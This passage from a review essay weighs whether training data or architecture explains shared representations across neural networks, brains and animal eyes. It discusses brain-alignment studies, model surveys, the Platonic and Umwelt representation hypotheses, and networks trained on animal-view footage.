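Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, varied the images much more. They trained three vision transformers from scratch, each with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights). A transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches should exchange information, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring points by design. All three networks had the same architecture and training method, and each was trained on 10 million images. One was trained on everyday images from sources such as Instagram and street views, one on satellite images, and one on fluorescence microscope images of cells. The training used no labels, so the task did not have to change with the images.

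Raugel and colleagues compared each network with brain scans of eight people viewing photographs of natural scenes. They fitted weights that predicted the scans from the network's activity, then scored each network by the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity for photographs left out of the fitting. They also checked whether early layers best matched early visual areas and later layers best matched areas further along. They used separate recordings from four people, made with a faster method, to test whether early layers matched the brain's earliest responses.

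All three networks became more like the brain as they trained, by all three measures, but the one trained on everyday images ended up the most brain-like on each. It led even in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and in a region at the front of the brain. The other two networks had partial success in early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that satellite, cell and everyday images share simple statistics, which are enough to start building early representations.

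This is some of the clearest evidence that data matters, because nothing else differed between the networks. However, the people in the scanner were looking at natural scenes, so the satellite and cell networks were tested on a kind of image they had not been trained on. This may have lowered their scores whatever features they had learned. Raugel and colleagues could have shown satellite images to all three networks to see how much this affects them, but nobody has brain scans from people who grew up seeing only satellite images.

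The experiment also compares the networks with brains, not with each other. Two networks can resemble the same brain and still differ greatly. If the activity of two units each has a correlation of 0.5 with the activity at one point in the brain, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1. The actual scores averaged only about 0.1 across the brain, which allows an even wider range. Comparing the three networks directly would tell us more about their shared features than their brain scores do.

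Architecture varied only in size. In a separate set of four networks trained on 1.7 billion everyday images, the average score rose from 0.096 for the smallest, with 21 million parameters, to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. This is a small gain for about 50 times as many parameters, but enlarging a transformer is a much smaller change than replacing it with another kind of network.

### The same images with a different task

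A network can also learn different features from the same images when its task changes. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They trained separate copies of two convolutional networks to name the shape, texture or colour, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify each property from the upper layers.

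Before the networks were trained, the classifier could decode all three properties better than chance. Colour was the easiest and texture the hardest. Training made the property that the task required easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and made the other two harder. The trained networks were more similar to an untrained network than to networks trained on a different task.

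The architecture still influenced which features the networks learned. In another test, Hermann and Lampinen made two properties always occur together, so that either was enough to do the task. The networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, which matched how easily each property could be read from the networks before training. When the data allows a network to use either of two features, it tends to learn the one its architecture already makes easier to extract.

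This may explain why architecture and data can both seem responsible for a shared feature. If every dataset contains several useful clues and every convolutional network starts with the same biases, the networks will learn to use the same clue even though none of the datasets required it. But these images were small and artificial, with clearly separate properties. In photographs, colour, shape and texture depend on one another in complicated ways, so it is harder to know which other clues a network could have used.

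### Large surveys of trained models

Surveys of existing models cover a wider range of designs than most laboratories could afford to train. Mahner and colleagues scored how often each dimension of 162 vision models recurred in the other models. They used matched groups of models to test one factor at a time.

| Factor | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models of four kinds, all trained to classify ImageNet | No significant difference |
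| Task | 23 models of one design, trained on different visual tasks | Clear difference, with object and scene recognition scoring highest |
| Amount of data | 6 models trained on ImageNet and 6 on a much larger version | No significant difference |
| Source of data | 7 CLIP models of one design, trained on different web collections | Scores varied less than among random sets of seven models |
| Range of data | 4 models of one design | Lowest score for a model trained only on faces |

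Since no single factor explained universality, Mahner and colleagues suggest that it reflects the visual world itself. In support, models with more universal dimensions predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex more accurately, and also predicted people's judgements of which objects are alike. The most universal dimensions were easier for people to interpret. People labelled 80 per cent of them as representing a kind of object or other concept, sometimes together with a visual property, but could find no clear meaning in 78 per cent of the least universal ones.

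The score measures how typical a model is, not how much any two models have in common. Suppose one model shares its animal dimensions with most other models, while a second shares its vehicle dimensions with them. Both could have an average score of 0.2 without sharing any dimensions with each other. Two architectures could therefore have equal scores and still lead to different features.

The result for architecture is also less certain than "no significant difference" suggests. Mahner and colleagues estimated that architecture explained 7 per cent of the variation in scores, but the data were compatible with anything from 0 to 29 per cent. The seven CLIP models may have similar scores because their training data matters little, or because they share an architecture and training method, in which case those factors do matter. Their datasets, which all came from the web, may also have been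 too similar to matter much. The training data of the four models in the last row differed more. The faces-only model scored 0.056 and the models trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106, but four models are too few to establish a general rule.

Mahner and colleagues cite earlier work, including a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues (2024), which found that training data and objective often matter more than architecture for how closely a network resembles brains and human behaviour. This is consistent with Mahner and colleagues' own result, because data could make a network more like a brain without making it more like other networks, especially if most of the others were trained on different data.

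In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. They found that the dimensions the networks shared were also the ones that most resembled activity in the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Like Mahner and colleagues, they attribute the shared dimensions to general properties of natural images, not to the details of any network. But all these networks process natural images, so comparing them cannot test whether natural images are responsible for the shared dimensions.

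How similar two networks appear depends on the images used for testing as well as those used for training. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) measured CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 sets of test images. The training objective was the main factor in whether pairs that were relatively similar on one set were also relatively similar on another. This pattern was most consistent among networks trained without labels or captions, and less so among networks trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and size did not seem to be major factors.

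This finding concerns how stable the similarity is, not how large, so two networks could be consistently unlike each other. It also means that a survey with one set of test images may give a misleading ranking, particularly for networks trained to classify. Mahner and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with cluttered scenes instead of photographs of single objects, and the models kept much the same order.

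### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has only an architecture and random weights, so training data cannot explain any structure in its representations. If untrained networks already resemble brains or one another, architecture must be at least part of the reason, along with any patterns in the test images.

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) tested this in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide networks with random weights to brain recordings from monkeys and humans. Convolutional designs with specific changes in dimensionality scored close to classic trained networks. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for designs that match the brain. The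 best ones, still with random weights, scored higher than trained image classifiers. But the search is a kind of learning, because it uses brain recordings to choose among designs, much as natural selection chooses among eyes.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained convolutional network resembled human V1 more closely than the same network did after standard training. The trained network classified 75 per cent of images correctly and the untrained one 10 per cent. In a control experiment, the untrained network again matched V1 more closely with all five sets of random starting weights. But its correlation with V1 was only 0.053, so neither network was a good model of that area.

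Transformers seem to depend more on training. In Raugel and colleagues' experiments, the largest transformer's average brain score rose from 0.03 to 0.09 during training. A transformer has to learn from examples much of what is built into a convolutional network's design. The relative importance of data and architecture may therefore depend on the architecture. But the studies use different brain recordings and measures, so a fair comparison would test both kinds of network in the same way, before and after training.

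Here too, a network's similarity to the brain can differ from its similarity to other networks. Mahner and colleagues found that untrained vision networks scored close to the minimum on their measure of universality. The object-related dimensions that trained networks share must therefore come from training, even if an untrained network has enough structure to predict some brain activity.

### Language models before and after training

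Surprisingly, training can make language models less alike. Usama and Chang compared 14 models from eight families, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They measured the similarity of each pair's representations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), then did the same for versions with random weights. CKA averaged 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for the untrained ones. The untrained models were also more alike when compared by nearest neighbours.

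Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared transformer design, and that learning makes them diverge as each develops its own way of processing text. This challenges the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that better models should agree more. Their other results are consistent with this conclusion. Models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), although mathematics was an exception. Agreement was also much higher in the layers before a model's correctness became detectable (0.875) than in the layers after it (0.274).

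But untrained networks can have a high similarity score without sharing meaningful features. Random weights still preserve crude properties of the input, such as which words occur in it, and networks with similar architectures may do so in similar ways. Training could replace this trivial similarity with a smaller amount of similarity based on meaning, so the overall score would fall even as the number of meaningful shared features rose.

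In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found a case in which the two measures give conflicting results. The study compared Qwen2, in which each word can draw only on earlier words, with FLAN-T5, whose encoder lets each word draw on the whole text.

| Networks | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models with the same direction of attention (Usama and Chang) | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
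| | Shared neighbours | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 (Cárdenas Piepereit) | CKA | 0.013 to 0.015 | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| | Shared neighbours | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

Training almost eliminated the similarity between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 as measured by CKA, but increased it at least threefold as measured by nearest neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few units with extremely large responses in the trained networks, as in the last row of the earlier example with dogs and cars. The nearest-neighbour result is more believable here because related words such as those in the test were closer together than expected by chance in the trained networks, but not in the untrained ones.

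Nearest neighbours do not explain why Usama and Chang found the opposite. Their untrained models may have been alike because they had nearly the same layout, whereas the layouts of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 differ more. The studies also used different texts and summarised each text's activity differently, so this explanation needs a direct test.

Cárdenas Piepereit also looked at whether architecture predicts which trained models are alike. Three of the four models came from different companies but had the same direction of attention. Their CKA with one another was 0.16 to 0.42, but at most 0.11 with the fourth model, FLAN-T5. By this measure, the direction of a model's attention mattered more than the company that trained it. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the two ranges overlapped and the result was inconclusive.

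A more practical test gave evidence for architecture. A small additional network learned to translate one model's activity into another's, and then had to pick the matching question from 20 candidates. It succeeded 45 to 50 per cent of the time between models with the same direction of attention, but only 5 per cent from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, the rate expected from guessing. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective and was the only model of its kind in the study, so the effects of attention and training objective can't be separated.

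### Why the results differ

Sorting the results by kind of feature resolves much of the conflict. Small filters depend on regularities that nearly all images have, so changing the dataset has little effect on them if the architecture stays the same. Object features require those objects to be in the training data, so a network trained only on faces would not be expected to develop a dimension for vehicles, whatever its architecture. This division is not exact, since Raugel found that everyday images gave an advantage even in V1, which responds to simple patterns.

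"Different data" can also mean a small change or a large one. Two collections of captioned pictures from the web contain many of the same things, so swapping one for the other is a weak test of whether data matters. Similarly, in the calculation by Gupta and colleagues, savanna photographs gave the same predicted retina as photographs from the mouse's habitat. Switching to satellite images or micrographs is a stronger test. Comparing a transformer with a larger transformer is likewise a weak test of whether architecture matters. Whichever factor a study varies less will tend to look unimportant.

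To compare the effects of data and architecture fairly, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment and compare the networks directly. They could train convolutional networks and transformers on everyday and satellite images, with several random starts for each combination. The similarities below are invented.

| What two networks share | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Architecture and images | 0.8 |
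| Architecture only | 0.6 |
| Images only | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.3 |

With these numbers, sharing an architecture raises similarity by 0.3, or by 0.4 if the networks also share images. Sharing images raises it by 0.1, or by 0.2 if they also share an architecture. This doesn't fit the argument from eyes to networks, which attributes similarity to shared data and not to shared architecture. If that argument were right, networks that share only their images should be almost as alike as those that share both, and networks that share only their architecture should be no more alike than those that share neither.

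Existing studies fill in parts of this table. Wu and colleagues found that networks from different families were clearly less alike than networks from the same family, even though all had trained on the same images. This counts against the prediction for shared images, although the families differed in training method as well as architecture. Guth and Ménard found similar filters in networks with the same design trained on different photographs, which counts against the prediction for shared architecture, at least for small features and similar data. In the networks with a narrow simulated optic nerve, the features also changed when only the layout changed.

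There is also direct evidence that shared data contributes to shared features. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as showing that overlap between datasets and between tasks makes networks more alike. This finding does not show how much a shared architecture adds.

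## How far the evidence from eyes carries over to networks

Experiments on networks have not fully separated the effects of training data from those of architecture. The argument from eyes is an attempt to settle the question with evidence from biology. Its fourth step competes with two recent hypotheses about why separate systems come to resemble each other.

### One world behind the data

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that capable networks develop similar representations because they all model the same world. A photograph of a grazing cow and a sentence about it both record the same event. Networks that learn well, whether from photographs or from text, should therefore learn the same patterns of which things occur together. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects.

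Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger networks should converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network is also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, which rules out many of the more complicated ones that would fit the same data.

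They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. A network there learns to distinguish things that occur close together in time from things that don't. Apart from a constant, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* approaches

$$K(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences. Both networks then learn the same similarities.

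Eyes do not meet that condition, because two different objects can look the same to one species and different to another. In an invented example, a monkey that can tell ripe fruit from unripe sees ripe fruit, unripe fruit and a rival at 10 per cent of moments each. The rival appears with ripe fruit at 4 per cent of moments and with unripe fruit at 1 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, the rival's similarity is 2 to ripe fruit and 0 to unripe fruit. A second monkey in the same forest cannot tell the fruits apart. It sees fruit at 20 per cent of moments and the rival with fruit at 5 per cent, so the rival's similarity to both kinds is 1.3. The best representation is therefore different for each monkey.

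Huh and colleagues expect two representations to align only as far as the inputs share information and the networks have the capacity to use it. They also make an exception for systems built for a narrow purpose or short of energy. A retina has few output cells and limited energy, so differences between species do not refute the Platonic hypothesis, but eyes are also a poor source of support for it.

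The Platonic hypothesis also conflicts with the argument from eyes. If features follow the training data, networks trained on different data should have different features, but the hypothesis predicts that their features will converge if both datasets are rich enough.

### How much of the convergence is real

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was, the more closely it matched the vision models. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that the second result is stronger evidence because models trained on the same data may merely have learned the same quirks. But Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four authors, objects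 that these pictures and captions contain very similar information by design.

The match was also weak. Its score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence between networks came from how it was measured. They began by asking why two random networks that have never seen data should score as similar at all (EPFL, *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*). One reason is width, because CKA gives unrelated networks a score above zero, and that score rises with the number of units relative to the number of test items. Another is depth, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and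 report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs that could match by chance, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Larger networks can therefore score as more similar without having more in common.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the test items so that each picture went with the wrong caption, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they found the score τ that chance alone exceeds about 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

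$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

Suppose two small networks have a similarity score of 0.40 and a τ of 0.30, while two large networks have a score of 0.60 and a τ of 0.55. The corrected scores are 0.14 for the small pair and 0.11 for the large pair, so the small networks are now the more similar pair.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement on neighbours in this test is about 0.01, so a score of 0.16 is well above chance. As the language models became more able, the pairs increasingly matched in which items are close together but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues say this "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis.

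The correction removes chance similarity, but it doesn't separate the effects of data from those of architecture. The models in the picture and caption test were all transformers, so their data differed much more than their general design. The shared neighbours probably come from learning, since an untrained transformer has no obvious way to match captions to pictures. But the test doesn't show whether a very different design would learn the same neighbours.

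Some evidence suggests that networks also converge when they are trained on data other than human photographs and text. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models of materials that organised the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern, regardless of architecture or training data. However, these models all learned to predict how atoms interact, so they shared an objective and the same underlying physics.

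Some critics accept that networks align but doubt the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* calls the appeal to an underlying reality unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes, more modestly, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their observations. This is enough to explain the origin of shared features, because it still predicts that networks trained on different but related data will become alike.

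### Similarity from overlapping constraints

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) use differences between species to argue against universal representations. Biologists use "umwelt" to mean the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. In their account, an animal's representations depend on its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, while a network's depend on its architecture, training data and objective. Two systems resemble each other where these constraints overlap, so a shared architecture is one cause of shared features.

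The two hypotheses interpret differences between systems in opposite ways. If every capable system approaches one best representation, a system that differs has either made errors or not finished learning. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful. The Bogong moth, for example, has visual neurons that act as a star compass. Even species that evolved in overlapping environments can differ, as mantis shrimps and reef fish do in their colour receptors, so the statistics of the surroundings cannot explain every difference.

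Bosch and colleagues reply to the surveys of networks that the models share a human-centred world. People took the photographs, mostly of places where people live, and named the categories. Engineers also borrowed parts of the architectures from human vision, such as processing in successive stages. Similar features in a hundred such models may therefore show only that the models belong to one cluster. Bosch and colleagues propose to test how far that cluster extends by using other architectures, other species' surroundings and other senses, such as smell and echolocation.

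This is a good objection to the surveys, but the evidence from animals is less decisive than Bosch and colleagues suggest. A difference can be systematic without being useful. They cite evidence that closely related species have more similar brain connectivity, but inheritance would produce this similarity whether or not the differences between species help the animals. Dolphins, for example, still lack a cone class that might now be useful to them.

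The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Bosch and colleagues attribute the evolution of similar photoreceptors in distantly related species to constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level". The list of constraints is so long that a researcher can nearly always find an overlap to explain a similarity or a mismatch to explain a difference. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to measure the overlap first and then predict which features two systems share.

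### What comparisons of eyes can establish

Even perfect evidence that habitats shape retinas would not establish the fourth step of the argument from eyes. If two tomato plants of one variety grow to different heights in different soils, soil affects height, but two varieties in the same soil may still grow to different heights. Similarly, evidence that different inputs produce different features does not show that the same input produces the same features under any architecture. Showing that would require an experiment that keeps the input fixed and changes the architecture.

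| Comparison | What varies | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower parts of one mouse retina | Scene, light and the use the mouse makes of each view | Genome, brain and ancestry | Receptive fields vary as Gupta and colleagues predicted, but the opsin gradient conflicts with the colour statistics of Abballe and Asari |
| Related sculpins at different depths in Lake Baikal | Light and way of life | Chromophore and much of the ancestry | Rod pigments differ with depth |
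| Mantis shrimps and fish on one reef | Ancestry, construction and behaviour | Light on the reef | Very different colour receptors |
| Transformers trained on everyday, satellite or cell images | Images | Architecture and training method | Different degrees of similarity to the human brain |
| Image classifiers with a wide or narrow simulated optic nerve | Architecture | Images and task | Striped or round receptive fields |

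The reef animals and the simulated optic nerves come closest to the converse experiment, and in both cases the features differ. But zebrafish and fruit flies, whose eyes evolved separately, both have colour channels that match the main components of natural light. Some features therefore persist despite a large change in construction and others do not, so neither kind of case supports a general rule.

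The argument's second problem is in its first step. The basic plan of vertebrate retinas is itself a set of shared features. Lampreys, mice and humans have had very different visual surroundings for hundreds of millions of years but still have corresponding photoreceptors and bipolar cells. The simplest explanation is common ancestry, which is the biological counterpart of a shared architecture. The evidence from eyes thus suggests that input explains some of the differences between retinas but that inheritance explains many of the similarities, and the argument's fourth step is about similarities.

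The converse experiment is practical in networks. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every unit's activity during training, and that the equations governing learning are explicit.

### Where eyes are a poor model for networks

Evolution changes an eye's construction along with its code, so visual input can shape the wiring that later generations inherit. A network's architecture usually stays fixed during training, but visual data can still influence it between training runs, because engineers keep the designs that work well on photographs. Convolution, for example, suits images in which neighbouring points are related. Huh and colleagues add that some designs succeed because they suit the available computer chips, which would make networks more alike for reasons unrelated to the world or the data.

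Animals also choose much of what they see, whereas most vision networks receive a fixed collection of images. EPFL reports that mice, for example, move to find better viewpoints when an object is hard to see. Two species in one meadow can receive different input because they look at different things from different heights. Sharing a habitat is therefore not the same as sharing training data, which weakens the point about species in overlapping environments. The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is also limited. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested it mainly on static images and text, and hardly at all on models that predict the results of actions.

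People select a network's training data, and their habits affect every large collection of photographs. They tend to place an object near the middle of the frame and keep it in focus. If networks trained on different collections share a detector for dogs' heads, the cause could be the structure of the world or people's habit of photographing their dogs. Developers also often want systems that perform as people do, which Huh and colleagues recognise as another possible source of convergence.

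The retina is also only the first stage of vision. Its receptive fields and colour channels are comparable to the early layers of a network, and at that level nearly all images have similar statistics. The retina has no counterpart to a network's car detector, so ganglion cells provide little evidence about whether such detectors depend on the training data or the network's design.

### Networks trained on an animal's view

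The positions make different predictions about a network trained on what another animal sees.

| Position | Different architectures, same animal footage | Animal footage against human photographs | Effect of larger networks and more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features come from training data | Nearly the same features | Different features wherever the images differ | No convergence unless the data become more alike |
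| Platonic hypothesis | Convergence in capable networks | Similar features, up to the limit of the shared information | Growing similarity |
| Umwelt hypothesis | Partial similarity | Similarity where the constraints overlap | Some differences remain |

Bosch and colleagues illustrate their prediction with a bee, which they think would not acquire human representations even with more brain capacity and data. They think explaining the differences that exist now is more useful than asking such questions about unlimited scale.

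Bar, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2024) trained networks without labels on *EgoPet*, a collection of 84 hours of video from cameras worn by animals, mostly cats and dogs. They tested the networks on three tasks, including predicting where a pet would go next and what ground a four-legged robot was walking on. These networks did better than others trained on Ego4D, which has 3,670 hours of video from people. The animals' video therefore contained something useful that the larger collection lacked. But the tasks measured performance, so the results do not show whether the networks' features were more like a dog's. People also chose the clips, mainly from TikTok and YouTube, and most of the cameras hung from the animals' necks.

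Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, measured how well the activity of neural networks predicted the responses of neurons in six visual areas of the mouse cortex to 118 natural scenes. Some networks were trained on ImageNet photographs and others on the view of a virtual rodent running through a maze. The networks trained on photographs predicted the responses better with every training objective used.

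This result seems to contradict the idea that an animal's own input produces its features. However, a simulated maze is a crude substitute for a mouse's surroundings, and the test used natural scenes, which favoured the networks trained on photographs. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that the simulated images need to be more realistic.

Other changes also improved the match to the mouse's brain. Reducing the images from 224 to 64 pixels across, closer to a mouse's acuity, raised one deep network's score from 26 to 33 per cent. Replacing labelled categories with a contrastive objective raised a shallower network's score from 37 to 41 per cent. This objective trains the network to respond similarly to altered copies of one image and differently to other images. Shallow networks matched the mouse's brain at least as well as much deeper ones, whereas earlier work on monkeys had favoured deep networks.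 Networks that named objects more accurately also matched the monkey's brain better, but not the mouse's. These results fit the Umwelt hypothesis better than the idea that all capable systems approach one representation. Even so, one small network scored 33 per cent before any training, so the images accounted for only part of its match.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) had much closer control over the animals' experience. They used results from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned through 60 degrees. The chicks later recognised it from 11 new ranges of viewpoints. Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber, recorded images as an artificial agent moved around it and trained networks on those images.

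Both convolutional networks and transformers learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints. When trained to treat successive images as related, nearly all of them did well and poorly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. This favours the data explanation, because networks with different architectures behaved like the chicks after similar visual experience.

Two further tests complicate that conclusion. Networks trained on video from cameras worn on people's heads recognised the object about as well overall as those trained on the chick's view, so the skill did not depend on that view. Architecture also contributed, since with chance at 50 per cent, an untrained network scored 60 per cent with 10 layers and 76 per cent with 34. One training method then raised the smaller network's score by 29 percentage points and the larger one's by only 4. Built-in structure and learning can therefore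 substitute for each other, and similar behaviour is not enough to determine which of them produced it.

A related experiment, reported in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), had a very different result. Chicks and artificial agents grew up in the same visual environments, and the agents had to show recognition through their own behaviour. Recognition from new viewpoints developed in 87 per cent of the chicks but only 5 per cent of the agents, so shared surroundings were not enough to give the agents the chicks' abilities. Pandey and colleagues had mostly used an easier test, in which they trained a classifier with labels to find out what information their networks contained.

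Neither chick experiment compared the networks' features with neurons. The network that Höfling and colleagues trained on film of mouse habitats did resemble retinal cells, but they had fitted it to recordings from those cells, so the film alone did not produce its features. The autoencoder of Qiu and colleagues is more relevant because it learned colour-opponent filters from mouse footage without any neural recordings, but they used only one design. The next step would be to train several architectures on the same footage, matched to a mouse's colour vision, acuity and gaze movements, and compare their features with one another and with the mouse's ganglion cells.
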